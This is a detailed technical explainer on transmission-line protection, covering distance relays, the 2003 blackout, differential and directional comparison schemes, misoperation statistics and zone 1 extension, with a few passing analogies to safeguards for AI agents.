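The circular shape of the mho characteristic gives some protection against tripping on load, because ordinary load is mostly resistive and so falls where the circle is narrow. If the current lags the voltage by 30 degrees, a 160-ohm circle reaches only 80 ohms, and it takes a load of about 2,500 A to cause a trip. But the lag increases when a line carries more reactive power, which sustains magnetic and electric fields instead of doing useful work. At 60 degrees the circle reaches 139 ohms, and if the voltage has also fallen to 90% of normal, about 1,300 A is enough.

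### The blackout of August 2003

All of these conditions occurred together in Ohio on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, three 345,000 V lines had already tripped after contact with trees, and their load had shifted to the lines still in service, including the Sammis-Star line. Its modelled current was 120% of its rating, and the modelled voltage at the Star substation was 90.8% of normal. The line's reactive flow was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day.

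At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay tripped the line, although there was no fault on it or beyond it. The relay worked as designed. The inquiry concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer load around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the blackout.

Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way. Several of them, in Michigan, had zone 2 relays that reached more than 200% past the end of the line and operated with no deliberate delay. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and tens of millions of people had lost power.

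The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also considered what might have happened if the relays had been slower. An overloaded conductor heats up and sags, but may take 20 to 30 minutes to touch anything. One line in the area carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. With an extra 15 minutes to an hour, operators or automatic schemes might have been able to disconnect some load and stop the collapse. The investigators acknowledged that even sophisticated modelling could not predict how long the delay would have been. They were certain, however, that the zone 2 and zone 3 trips, though not the cause of the blackout, had greatly expanded and accelerated it.

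Zone 3's delay of one to two seconds did not prevent these trips, because it is meant to give another relay time to clear a distant fault first. Sammis-Star had no fault to clear, so the overload persisted until the timer ran out. A delay helps distinguish between possible causes only if something happens during the delay that tells them apart. Similarly, an AI safeguard that waited before stopping an agent would gain nothing if a false alarm and a real fault looked the same throughout the wait.

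Later in the collapse, a power surge also caused zone 1 relays to trip a series of lines along the border between the New York grid and its neighbour to the south. Zone 1 gives certainty about where a fault is, but only on the assumption that a low impedance means there is a fault.

### The loadability rule

Removing zone 3 avoids such trips but also removes the remote back-up. Many North American regions had already removed it on lines of 230,000 V and above. After the blackout, NERC ordered transmission owners to review their zone 3 settings on all lines at those voltages. The inquiry recommended extending the review to important lines at 115,000 and 138,000 V, and looking for zone 2 relays set like zone 3 relays.

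A binding rule followed in 2010, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approved PRC-023-1, a NERC standard on relay loadability. Relay loadability is the load a line can carry before its own relay trips it. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) explains that owners must follow specific criteria when setting relays that respond to load, while making sure the relays still detect faults reliably.

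The current version is PRC-023-6. FERC (2024) approved it in January 2024, and it took effect on 1 April 2024, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2024). WECC's *Periodic Data Submittals Subject to Enforcement* (2026) still includes this version in its January 2026 list.

The latest revision removed a separate requirement for out-of-step blocking, which prevents relays from tripping while groups of generators swing against each other. The requirement was meant to ensure that blocking did not stop relays from tripping for real faults under heavy load. NERC considered it redundant, and FERC's staff asked for an explanation before the approval. NERC confirmed that it would use the main requirement on relay settings to assess any failure to meet the old obligation.

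## How does comparing the boundaries of a zone locate a fault without waiting?

The distance relay at substation A, at one end of a 100 km line, cannot distinguish a fault at 98 km from one at 102 km because the two impedances differ by less than its measurement error. Measuring the current at substation B, at the far end, easily distinguishes them. A fault at 102 km draws current into the line at A and out at B, whereas a fault at 98 km draws current in at both ends if both substations have a source behind them. Differential protection compares the currents at the boundaries of a zone and trips when they do not balance.

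### The balance of currents

Charge does not build up in a conductor, so whatever current enters a healthy line also leaves it. Engineers count current as positive when it flows into the zone, which makes a current that leaves negative. The differential current of a line with two ends is then:

I_d = |I1 + I2|

Because the currents alternate, the addition must account for their timing as well as their size. Two equal currents cancel if they are half a cycle apart and add up if they are in step. The British engineers Charles Merz and Bernard Price introduced the principle in 1904. Their system used a pilot wire to carry a sample of the current from one end of a feeder to the other.

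The same sum works for any number of boundaries. A line with three ends and two breakers at each end has six currents per conductor, and all six should add up to zero. Miller, Burger and colleagues (2009) point out in *Modern Line Current Differential Protection Solutions* that the current transformers mark the edges of the zone. A similar safeguard for AI agents would need some quantity that balances at a boundary, and it is not obvious that one exists.

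Xue, Kasztenny and colleagues (2012), in *Line Differential Protection Under Unusual System Conditions*, stress that the currents balance on any line without a fault, even when the line is overloaded or generators swing against each other. In principle, a differential relay would therefore not have tripped the Sammis-Star line in 2003, because the excess current that entered the line also left it. However, a relay that does not trip during an overload does nothing to relieve it. Xue and colleagues warn that more secure relays can leave the whole system worse off if no other scheme is ready to shed load or split the network in a planned way.

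### Percentage restraint

In practice, the measured currents never cancel exactly, because current transformers have small errors that grow with the current. A fixed threshold high enough to exceed the worst error during a heavy fault outside the zone would miss weak faults inside it.

Percentage restraint solves this by raising the threshold as the current rises. The relay calculates a second quantity, the restraint, which reflects the overall level of current. Here it is the average of the two magnitudes:

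I_r = (|I1| + |I2|) / 2

The relay trips only if I_d exceeds both a fixed minimum (the pickup) and a set percentage (the slope) of I_r. Suppose the pickup is 0.2 and the slope is 30%, with all currents in multiples of the line's rated current.

| Situation | Measured at end 1 | Measured at end 2 | I_d | I_r | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 1 in | 1 out | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Holds |
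| External fault, 10% error at end 2 | 10 in | 9 out | 1 | 9.5 | 2.85 | Holds |
| External fault, 40% error at end 2 | 10 in | 6 out | 4 | 8 | 2.4 | Trips wrongly |
| Internal fault, heavy | 6 in | 4 in | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | Trips |
| Internal fault through a dry branch | 1.2 in | 0.8 out | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | Trips |

A fixed threshold of 0.3 would have made the relay trip wrongly for the 10% error, and one of 2.85 would have made it miss the dry branch.

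In general, if one current transformer reads low by a fraction e during an external fault, the ratio of differential current to restraint is:

I_d / I_r = e / (1 − e/2)

An error of 10% gives a ratio of about 11%, and an error of 40% gives 50%. A slope of 30% tolerates errors of up to about 26%.

### When a current transformer saturates

An error of 40% is possible because a saturated current transformer can lose much of its output. Steepening the slope to 60% at all currents would allow for this error, but it would also raise the threshold for the dry branch from 0.3 to 0.6, and the relay would miss the branch.

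Many relays therefore have two slopes. The lower one applies at ordinary currents, where the transformers are accurate, and the steeper one above a break point. If the slope changes from 30% to 60% once the restraint exceeds 3, the threshold for the saturated case is 60% of 8, or 4.8, so the false difference of 4 no longer causes a trip. The relay still detects the dry branch.

Some relays draw the second, steeper line from the break point instead of from zero, which avoids a sudden jump in the threshold. In this example the threshold would then be 0.9 + 0.6 × (8 − 3) = 3.9, and the relay would still trip wrongly.

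A second slope can also delay a needed trip at high currents. Suppose lightning causes a fault beyond the line and a weaker fault on the line itself, so that 8 units enter at one end and 5 leave at the other. The differential current is 3 and the restraint is 6.5. With a 30% slope, the threshold would be 1.95 and the relay would trip. With the 60% slope, the threshold is 3.9, so the relay does not trip until the outside fault has cleared.

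In severe cases, hardly any setting works. In *Tutorial on Operating Characteristics of Microprocessor-Based Multiterminal Line Current Differential Relays*, Kasztenny, Benmouyal and colleagues (2011) calculate an external fault of 19 times the rated current on a short 120,000 V line. They assume that the transformer at one end saturates and delivers only a tenth of the true current, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The false differential current is 19.1. The restraint, which they calculate as the sum of the two magnitudes instead of the average, is 20.9, so the relay needs a slope of at least 91.4% to avoid tripping. But even a perfect internal fault produces a differential current of only 100% of the restraint, which leaves almost no room for a setting that ignores this external fault and still trips for internal ones.

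External-fault detection avoids this by using the first few milliseconds, before the core saturates. A fault outside the zone raises the restraint immediately while the differential current stays near zero, whereas a fault inside it raises both together. In the simulation by Kasztenny and colleagues, the differential current stays near zero for 5 milliseconds after an external fault. The detector checks for a rising restraint without a matching differential current over 3/16 of a cycle, about 3 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

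After the detector identifies an external fault, the relay can increase its restraint for a while. Doubling the restraint in the 40% case raises the threshold from 2.4 to 4.8, so the relay does not trip. This reduces sensitivity only temporarily, whereas a permanently steep slope would reduce it for every fault. If the dry branch fell during that period, the doubled restraint would keep the relay from tripping. The detector also needs frequent, accurate samples from every boundary, which are easy to get on a busbar and harder to get on a long line.

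### Comparing the ratio instead

Another design divides one end's current by the other's and plots the ratio on a graph called the alpha plane. In an ideal external fault the ratio is −1, because the currents are equal and opposite. The relay does not trip if the ratio falls in a region around that point, but trips if the ratio is outside that region and the differential current is above the pickup setting.

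One setting controls how far the two magnitudes may differ, and another controls how far the timing may shift. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the relay tolerates a fourfold difference in magnitude. The 40% error gives a ratio of −0.6, well within the region the relay tolerates. The dry branch gives a ratio of about −0.67, which is also within that region, so this relay would miss the branch.

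To recover the lost sensitivity, relays make a second comparison using the sum of the three conductors' currents at each end. Balanced load currents cancel in this sum, so they add nothing to the differential current or the restraint, and a weak fault from one conductor to earth is easier to detect. *Transmission Line Setting Calculations* (Thompson, Heidfeld and Oakes, 2021) suggests a pickup of 0.1 to 0.2 times the rated current for such sensitive elements.

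The second comparison also helped in a simulation by Xue and colleagues in which two conductors touched earth while two parts of the network were swinging far out of step. The current in each conductor stayed nearly equal and opposite at the two ends for about 200 milliseconds, so the ordinary comparison would not have detected the fault during that time. The sum of the three currents revealed it quickly. But the sum is vulnerable to current transformer saturation. If a balanced external fault saturates one transformer, the three currents at that end stop cancelling, while those at the other end still sum to zero. The relay then has a false differential current and no genuine current to restrain it, so it depends on external-fault detection.

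### A channel between the ends

On a busbar, a single relay can receive all the currents through local wiring, but a line needs a relay at each end and a communication channel between them. Each relay sends its measurements to the other and makes the calculation independently.

Early schemes sent the current itself along pilot wires, which worked only on very short lines because the signal weakened with distance. Digital channels removed that limit, but many of them carry only 64,000 bits per second, a rate inherited from telephone networks. That allows about 260 bits in a quarter of a cycle, including addresses and error checks. Some schemes exchange only yes-or-no signals instead of measurements.

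The relays also have to compare currents measured at the same instant. The usual method, called ping-pong, estimates the one-way delay by timing a message to the other relay and back, subtracting the time spent at the far end, and halving the rest. If 10 milliseconds remain after the subtraction, the relay treats the delay as 5 milliseconds in each direction.

Halving is correct only if both directions take equally long. Suppose the communication network reroutes one direction, so that a message takes 3 milliseconds to go out and 7 to come back. The relay still assumes 5 each way and compares currents that are 2 milliseconds apart. On a healthy line carrying a current I at frequency f, a timing error Δt produces a false differential current of:

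I_d = 2 × I × sin(π × f × Δt)

The table applies this formula at 60 hertz to the relay from the worked example, with a 30% slope and the line at its rated load.

| Difference between the two directions | Timing error | False differential current | Result on a healthy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.5 ms | 19% of the load current | Holds |
| 2 ms | 1 ms | 38% | Trips wrongly |
| 3 ms | 1.5 ms | 56% | Trips wrongly |
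| 4 ms | 2 ms | 74% | Trips wrongly |

A saturated current transformer causes trouble only during a heavy fault, but a timing error can trip a line under ordinary load. A timing error can also hide a fault. Kasztenny and colleagues give the example of an internal fault with currents of 2 and 3 units, one-sixth of a cycle apart. The true differential current is 4.36 units, but a timing error of 2 milliseconds in the unfavourable direction reduces the measured value to 3.20. Miller and colleagues warn that a large enough asymmetry can disable the protection completely.

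The alpha plane tolerates more misalignment than a percentage slope, because a timing error rotates the ratio without changing its size. Both designs still reach their limits as the error approaches a quarter of a cycle, about 4 milliseconds.

A dedicated optical fibre has the same delay in both directions, but it is expensive, so many lines share a communication network with other traffic. Satellite clocks can instead give both relays a common time, but engineers are reluctant to depend on them, partly because someone can jam or imitate the signal. Kasztenny and colleagues conclude that differential protection of a line is not reliable without either a reasonably symmetrical channel or an acceptable external clock.

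### When the channel fails

A relay that receives no data from the other end cannot calculate a differential current. If the link has failed in only one direction, the relay that still receives data can keep comparing the currents and send the other relay a direct trip command. On a line with three ends, one relay that receives all the data can do this for the other two.

If the link fails in both directions, the line loses its differential protection. Utilities can add a second channel on another route. Line differential relays have also traditionally included a basic distance function for this situation, though Miller and colleagues note that it is typically slower and may not perform as well as a full distance relay. Clearing faults near the ends of the line then has to wait for the zone 2 delay again.

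Distance protection needs a voltage measurement, which can also fail. For that case, Thompson and colleagues describe a simple overcurrent element that an engineer can enable only when both the channel and the voltage signal are missing. It waits 8 to 12 cycles, or 0.13 to 0.2 seconds at 60 hertz, so that the neighbouring line's fast protection can act first.

False data can be more dangerous than missing data. If a technician accidentally connects the channel back to the relay that sent the message, the relay adds its own current to itself. The differential current is then twice the load current, as it would be for a fault fed equally from both ends. Relays therefore attach an address to each message and reject any from the wrong sender.

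Maintenance can create a similar error. Thompson and colleagues describe someone who isolates the relay at one end, forgets the other, and opens a test switch on the current transformer. The measurement drops to zero, so the whole load current looks like a fault. They advise setting the pickup 10% to 20% above the load where possible, which prevents this trip but reduces sensitivity. If that setting is too high to detect the weakest internal fault, they use a lower one.

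### Current that leaves between the measurements

A line can lose current along its length even without a fault. The conductors and the earth act as a capacitor, which draws a charging current from the line. Kasztenny and colleagues simulate a three-ended 275,000 V line, 300 km in total length, with a charging current of 230 A. Miller and colleagues report that the charging current on some 765,000 V lines can exceed 1,000 A and be larger than either the load or the fault current.

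Restraint does not help when an operator first connects a line at one end. All the charging current enters there and none leaves at the other end, as with an internal fault fed from one side. The simple remedy is to raise the pickup. Thompson and colleagues recommend setting it to two to three times the charging current, to allow for the surge at switch-on.

A better remedy is to calculate the charging current and subtract it. Each relay multiplies its share of the line's capacitance by the rate at which its local voltage changes. On a line with three ends, each share is one-third, or one-half if only two relays have a voltage measurement. These results add up to the total charging current, and the relays do not have to send each other their voltages.

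Tapped loads cause a similar imbalance. A utility may connect a transformer partway along a line to supply a nearby town without building a full substation. If no current transformer at the tap sends measurements to the line's relays, the town's load looks like a fault on the line. A short circuit in the town's own network does too, so the relays may have to be coordinated with the town's protection, which differential relays do not normally require.

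The false difference can be large. In *Application of Current Differential Protection to Tapped Transmission Lines*, Kasztenny, Voloh and colleagues calculate the effect of a fault just outside two parallel 220,000 V lines with several tapped transformers. On one line, the faulty conductor carried 1,204 A at one end and 840 A at the other, a difference of 364 A. In the two healthy conductors, the difference was 240 A against an average of 257 A, so the relay would need a slope of 93% to avoid tripping. The parallel line would need 103%. Both slopes are below the 200% that a clear internal fault gives when calculated with the same average, as in the worked example, but Kasztenny and colleagues still consider them unacceptable.

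Most of this false difference came from transformers that fed equal, simultaneous currents into all three conductors. Removing these currents from the differential signal reduced the required slope to 16%. But removing them also reduces the signal from a real fault between one conductor and earth by a third, and the relay can no longer reliably identify the faulty conductor.

Another option is to let the differential relay trip only if a local distance or overcurrent relay also detects a fault. The engineer sets the local relay to detect faults on the line but not beyond the tapped transformer. This works well if both ends have a strong source. At a weak end, the local relay may not detect a fault and would then block a correct trip, so the strong end has to send a trip command or share its local relay's signal.

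### Which zone, but not which point

Differential protection identifies the faulty zone but not the position of the fault within it. If a fault on the line from A to B draws 10 units of current, the differential current is 10 whether the fault is 5 km or 95 km from A. Only the share of current from each end changes. This is enough for tripping, because the breakers at both ends have to open in either case. A repair crew needs a separate estimate of the distance.

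For a fault outside the zone, the differential current stays at zero, so the relay provides no back-up for neighbouring zones. Engineers therefore keep distance or time-graded relays as back-up, and these still need their full delays.

A distance function inside the differential relay can provide some of this back-up, but it shares the relay's power supply, current transformers and hardware, so one failure could disable both.

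### Grids with many inverters

According to Slane and Mate, a primary reason protection fails to act is the low fault current of inverters, which slows or blocks overcurrent relays. Thompson and colleagues put the typical fault current at only 1.2 to 1.3 times the rated current. At 1.3 times, the inverse-time relay from the earlier inverter example would take almost 18 seconds to trip.

A distance relay's calculation allows for a weak source, but it also relies on assumptions about how the fault current divides among the three conductors. In an inverter, control software largely determines this division. Quintero, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of converter current limiting and prioritization on protection*, simulated faults on one line of a standard 39-node test network, modified so that inverters supplied more than half of its power. They placed a fault between two conductors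 and earth at 80% of the line's length. Measured between one conductor and earth, the fault appeared at anywhere from 81% to 125%, depending on the inverters' control method. The reading was closest to the true position with conventional generators only.

A reading of 81% is just outside a zone 1 set to 80%, so the relay would wait for zone 2. A reading of 125% would also fall outside a zone 2 that reaches 120%. The measurement between the two faulty conductors was much more accurate, which might still allow the relay to trip. But for a fault at the far end of the line, that measurement briefly fell inside zone 1, so the relay could trip a healthy line unless another check blocked it.

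Differential protection does better because it needs a strong current from only one end. Xue and colleagues simulated a wind generator on a 69,000 V line, of a common type in which an inverter supplies only the generator's rotor. During a short circuit between all three conductors, the generator's steady alternating current fell to a fraction of its normal load current, too little for many overcurrent and distance relays. But if the grid supplies 8 units and the wind farm 0.3, the differential current is between 7.7 and 8.3, depending on the timing of the wind farm's current. The restraint is 4.15, so a slope of 30% gives a threshold of about 1.2, and the relay trips easily.

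Xue and colleagues prefer differential protection for connecting wind farms, and Thompson and colleagues recommend it for lines where inverters are the only source at one end. Thompson, both of Thompson's colleagues, and most of Xue's group worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes these relays. Quintero and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that the method generally identified internal faults correctly across different control methods and fault resistances.

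However, they found that for some external faults, the ratio on the alpha plane moved briefly into the region for internal faults, which could make a relay trip wrongly. In one case this happened for three samples in a conductor that had no fault. The same external fault did not have this effect when all the generators were conventional. A relay can avoid such trips by requiring the imbalance to last longer, but this also adds a short delay to every genuine trip.

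## Can a yes-or-no signal replace precise measurement?

Differential protection needs accurate measurements from both ends of a line and a channel that keeps them aligned to within about a millisecond. Directional comparison needs much less. The relay at each end determines only whether a fault is in front of it, towards the protected line, or behind it, and sends the other end a yes-or-no signal. If both relays detect the fault in front of them, it is on the line between them.

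### Direction instead of distance

On the 100 km line from A to B, a fault at 98 km is in front of the relay at B and a fault at 102 km is behind it. The relay at B can therefore distinguish the two faults that the relay at A could not, even if its own distance estimate is poor.

The relay at A only has to detect every fault on the line, so its reach must extend safely past B. In *Permissive or Blocking Pilot Protection Schemes?*, Kasztenny, Mynam and colleagues (2020) suggest a reach of about 120% of the line's impedance for a simple line with two ends. On the example line that is 48 ohms, the same as zone 2. They advise against reaching much further, because the relay at A would then detect more faults beyond B, and the relay at B would have to recognise each one as behind it.

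Engineers call these arrangements pilot schemes. One bit from each end is enough, and uneven channel delays matter less than in differential protection because they only make a signal arrive slightly late. But the settings take more work. Kasztenny and colleagues report that utilities often install one scheme of each kind on the same line, as two independent systems.

Direction can also be hard to judge. When the fault is right beside the substation, the relay's reference voltage falls almost to zero. In *Performance Issues With Directional Comparison Blocking Schemes*, Stevens, Fischer and Kasztenny call this the most arduous case. In networks with many loops, the sensitive elements that detect weak earth faults can give conflicting directions for a fault outside the line, even when both are working correctly.

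### Tripping if the far end agrees

In a permissive scheme, a relay trips if it detects a fault in front of it and receives a signal that the other relay does too. For the fault at 98 km, the sequence is:

1. The relay at B detects a fault 2 km in front of it. Its zone 1 trips at once, and it sends a permissive signal to A.
2. The relay at A also detects a fault in front of it, but too far away for its own zone 1.
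3. The signal from B arrives, and the relay at A trips.

Stevens and colleagues say the extra time is typically 30 to 50 milliseconds, compared with a third of a second for zone 2. For the fault at 102 km, the relay at B sends no signal, so the relay at A trips only if the fault outlasts A's zone 2 delay. On a line with three ends, each relay needs permission from the other two.

The scheme loses its fast trip if the far relay cannot detect the fault, which can happen when breaker B is open or the source behind it is weak, for example when inverters are the only source. The usual remedy is an echo, in which the relay at B sends back any permissive signal it receives, provided it detects no fault behind it, so that the relay at A can trip.

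### Tripping unless the far end blocks it

In a blocking scheme, a relay sends a blocking signal when it detects a fault behind it. A relay that detects a fault in front of it waits briefly and trips if no blocking signal arrives. Thompson and colleagues give the wait as one to two cycles, or 17 to 33 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

The wait must cover the longest time the channel can take, plus a margin. If the forward element at one end is faster than the backward element at the other, the wait must also cover that difference. But it must be short enough to meet the target clearing time. Stevens and colleagues describe a utility that aimed to clear faults at the far end of a line within six cycles, or 120 milliseconds at 50 hertz. The table shows the utility's calculation, converted to milliseconds.

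| Step | Two high-speed relays | Two conventional relays |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault and ordering the trip | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Auxiliary tripping relay | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Breaker | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Time left to wait for a blocking signal | 55 ms | 45 ms |
| Total | 120 ms | 120 ms |

When the relays and the channel all work, the two kinds of scheme differ only in speed. A permissive scheme trips as soon as the signal arrives, while a blocking scheme always waits long enough for the slowest signal to arrive.

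### When the signal is lost

The table shows how the relay at A responds to the two faults, assuming that nothing alerts it to a failed channel.

| Fault | Channel | Permissive scheme | Blocking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, at 98 km | Works | Trips when the signal arrives | Trips after the short wait |
| External, at 102 km | Works | Holds | Holds |
| Internal, at 98 km | Fails | Trips only after the zone 2 delay of 0.33 s | Trips after the short wait |
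| External, at 102 km | Fails | Holds | Trips a healthy line |

Without the channel, the permissive scheme is no faster than ordinary distance protection, which is slow for faults near the ends of the line. The blocking scheme stays fast but trips when it should not. Kasztenny and colleagues conclude that when failures occur, permissive schemes lose dependability and blocking schemes lose security.

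A protection scheme can therefore be fast and selective using two coarse local judgments and a one-bit message. The designer chooses which way the scheme errs when a message is lost. Similarly, the designer of an AI safeguard with several monitors would have to decide whether a missing message should stop an agent or let it continue.

The choice between permissive and blocking schemes for power lines has historically depended on the type of channel. Power-line carrier sends the signal along the conductors of the protected line, so a fault on that line can destroy the signal just when a permissive scheme needs it. A blocking scheme needs the signal only for faults elsewhere, when the protected line is intact.

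To reduce the harm from a lost signal, Stevens and colleagues recommend sending the blocking signal over two separate paths, either of which is enough to prevent the trip.

They also describe a guard signal, which monitors the channel and must confirm that it is healthy before the blocking scheme can trip. A channel failure then prevents fast tripping, as it does in a permissive scheme. By contrast, an addition to permissive schemes called unblocking lets the relay trip without permission for a short time after the channel drops out, on the assumption that a fault on the line has destroyed the signal.

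Digital channels can carry several bits at no extra cost. Kasztenny and colleagues use two bits in a combined scheme that trips quickly, without the wait a blocking scheme requires, and needs fewer additions than a permissive scheme.

### When the relays do not match

A working channel does not help if the far relay fails to send a blocking signal, so the backward element at B must respond to every external fault that the forward element at A can detect. Stevens and colleagues studied a utility whose blocking schemes generally performed very well for faults on the protected line but less well for faults outside it.

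In one case, bird droppings caused an earth fault on one of two parallel lines, and the healthy line also tripped. Four transformers near the fault gave the earth current an easier path, so too little flowed through the healthy line for its nearer relay to send a blocking signal. The relay at the other end was about three times more sensitive, so it detected the fault and, with no blocking signal to stop it, tripped. Standard tests afterwards found no problem because the test currents did not reproduce the fault's unusual mixture of currents.

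In the second case, the utility had replaced one of a line's two old relays with a faster model. When a fault occurred outside the line, the new relay detected it 13 milliseconds before the old one did. The blocking signal arrived 2 milliseconds before the wait ended, but the new relay's input took longer than that to register it, so the healthy line tripped. The utility then extended the wait as far as its fault-clearing target allowed.

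Using the same type of relay at both ends makes such mismatches less likely. Thompson and colleagues warn that engineers can never fully match the sensitivity of two different types.

Parallel lines also cause problems while a fault is being cleared. If one breaker on the faulty line opens before the other, the current in the healthy line can reverse. The relay on the healthy line that had detected the fault behind it now detects it in front. If this happens before the other relay's permissive signal has stopped, the relay could trip and disconnect the healthy line.

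To prevent this, a relay that has detected a fault behind it for about one cycle stays blocked for several more cycles. The block could delay a necessary trip if a second fault then occurred on the line itself, so in some designs zone 1 can cancel the block.

### Logic interlocking on distribution lines

Distribution engineers avoid the long delays of time grading by using a blocking scheme called logic interlocking. Every relay that detects a fault current sends a hold signal to the next relay towards the source. The relay nearest the fault receives no hold signal, because no relay beyond it detects the current, so it trips after a short wait while the others hold.

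The four-relay line described earlier had definite-time delays of 1.8, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 seconds, in order from the source. Suppose the relays use hold signals instead, and each waits 0.1 seconds for one. For a fault just beyond relay 4, all four relays detect the current. Relay 4 holds relay 3, relay 3 holds relay 2 and relay 2 holds relay 1, so only relay 4 trips. For a fault in the first section, only relay 1 detects the current, and it trips after 0.1 seconds instead of 1.8.

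With a breaker time of 0.1 seconds, that fault lasts 0.2 seconds instead of 1.9 and releases about a tenth of the energy. Adding more relays would not lengthen the interlocked delay, because all the relays send their hold signals at nearly the same time.

The wait can be short because it only has to cover the detection of the fault and the delivery of a message. A grading margin also has to cover the opening of the next breaker. Thompson and colleagues list typical delays for transmission lines that show the difference:

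| What the relay waits for | Delay in cycles | Delay at 60 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| A blocking signal | 1–2 | 17–33 ms |
| The neighbouring protection to clear the fault | 8–12 | 133–200 ms |
| The same, with time for back-up if a breaker fails | 18–24 | 300–400 ms |

Logic interlocking still needs time grading for back-up. If breaker 4 jams, relay 4 keeps detecting the current and holding relay 3. Engineers can therefore apply the hold signal only to the fast trip and leave a slower, graded element active in each relay, so that the long delays apply only when something has failed.

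A broken signal wire has the same effect as a failed channel in a blocking scheme. If relay 3 doesn't receive the hold signal from relay 4, both trip, and customers on the healthy third section lose power.

A false hold signal can also delay a necessary trip. If a generator or a large motor beyond relay 4 feeds current back into a fault on the third section, relay 4 may detect that current and hold relay 3. Directional relays prevent this by not responding to current flowing back towards the source.

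### What the misoperation figures show

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that North America's misoperation rate fell from 6.4% in 2020 to 5.6% in 2024. Misoperations fell by 85 over that period, while protection operations increased. Regional rates in 2024 ranged from 4.3% in Texas to 12.3% in the north-east, where flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment contributed to an unusually high count.

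Some regional misoperation rates were higher in 2025 than in 2024. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* (2026) gives a rate of 6.0% for Texas, with significant increases in misoperations from communication systems, measuring circuits and unknown causes. MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026), which covers the middle of the continent, gives 6.3%, slightly above the region's 2024 rate. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for western North America in the last quarter of 2025.

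NERC's *2024 BES Misops Workshop Presentations* (2024) break down the continent-wide totals by cause.

| Cause | 2019 | 2023 | Share of 2023 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 328 | 243 | 22% |
| Relay failures | 236 | 199 | 18% |
| Measuring circuits (AC system) | 162 | 125 | 11% |
| Errors left behind by staff after work | 132 | 115 | 10% |
| Communication failures | 128 | 109 | 10% |
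| Other known causes | 108 | 102 | 9% |
| Unknown | 92 | 89 | 8% |
| Design errors | 57 | 54 | 5% |
| Logic errors | 49 | 43 | 4% |
| Battery supply and control circuits (DC system) | 52 | 41 | 4% |
| Total | 1,344 | 1,120 | |

Communication failures therefore caused about one misoperation in ten. Their share can vary considerably by location. In MRO's region, they caused only 5% of the 78 misoperations in the summer of 2025. At one utility described in NERC's *Initiatives to Address and Reduce Misoperations* (2018), communication equipment and paths accounted for 22% of misoperations over almost four years. The utility attributed a significant share of its misoperations to blocking schemes and prioritized improving its worst-performing communication-assisted schemes.

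The causes do not show which type of scheme was involved. For example, the unnecessary trip after the bird-droppings fault would probably count as a settings error, although it happened because a blocking signal was missing.

There is less evidence by scheme type, but it fits the failure table. Wernette, an engineer at MRO, summarises two white papers in *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations*. According to the papers, misoperations of blocking and overcurrent schemes often accompany faults outside the protected zone and are more likely than other misoperations to cause multiple outages. When a blocking scheme trips a healthy line during a fault on a neighbouring line, the network loses both lines at once.

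These findings do not establish that blocking schemes fail more often than permissive ones, because that would require knowing how many of each are in service. NERC's workshop material includes a similar warning about comparing relay technologies without an inventory. NERC (2026) planned to publish the first edition of a new annual report by the end of 2026, which may provide more detail through in-depth analysis of individual events for protection engineers.

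## When do engineers disconnect too much at once and restore afterwards?

If the channel between substations A and B fails, the relay at A takes an extra third of a second to clear a fault near B. Zone 1 extension removes this delay without a channel. The relay at A trips at once for every fault that could be on its line, including some that are on the next line. Its breaker then recloses to restore the supply.

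### Zone 1 extension

Zone 1 of the relay at A normally reaches 32 ohms, or 80 km along the 100 km line. With the extension, it starts at 48 ohms, or 120 km, which is a common setting. For a fault at 98 km, the sequence is:

1. The relays at A and B both trip at once.
2. The breakers stay open for a set period, called the dead time, while the hot gas left by the arc disperses.
3. The relay at A cuts its zone 1 back to 80 km.
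4. The breakers reclose. If the fault has gone, the line stays in service. If it persists, the relay at B trips at once, the relay at A trips after its zone 2 delay of 0.33 seconds, and both breakers stay open.

The table shows how the relay at A responds to faults on either side of substation B.

| Fault | First response at A | After reclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, at 98 km | Trips at once | Line stays in service |
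| Lasting, at 98 km | Trips at once | Trips after 0.33 s and stays open |
| Transient, at 102 km | Trips at once, though its own line is healthy | Line stays in service |
| Lasting, at 102 km | Trips at once, though its own line is healthy | Starts timing, then resets when the next line's relay trips |

The final result is selective in all four cases, but the first trip is faster than in ordinary distance protection and sometimes disconnects a healthy line.

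Designs differ in how far they extend the relay's reach. In ABB's *REL300 Instruction Manual*, the extended reach is 1.25 times the normal one, so a zone 1 set to 80% of the line extends to its end. With a measurement error of 5%, such a relay could miss a fault in the last 5 km of a 100 km line. A reach of 120% would cover that fault.

The extension shortens the time that current flows into a transient fault but lengthens it for a lasting one. Suppose the relay and breaker need 0.07 seconds in addition to any deliberate delay. If the relay waited for zone 2 and did not reclose, any fault at 98 km would draw current from A for 0.40 seconds. With the extension, a transient fault there draws current for only 0.07 seconds, but a lasting fault draws it twice, for 0.07 and then 0.40 seconds. The extension reduces the average time that fault current flows if more than about 18% of faults are transient.

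A fault on one line can also disconnect its neighbour. If each line has ten faults a year, spread evenly along it, two of those on the next line fall within its first 20 km and also open the breaker at A. That breaker then trips for twelve faults a year instead of ten, which adds to its wear. If A is the only source, everyone supplied through substation B loses power during the dead time.

UCAIug's *Distance protection*, a request to add signals to an international standard for substation equipment, describes a scheme that extends zone 1 only when automatic reclosing is in service and the channel is out of service. Without reclosing, a fault at 102 km would leave the healthy line disconnected until an operator reconnected it. The extension is unnecessary when the channel is working.

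### How many faults disappear on their own?

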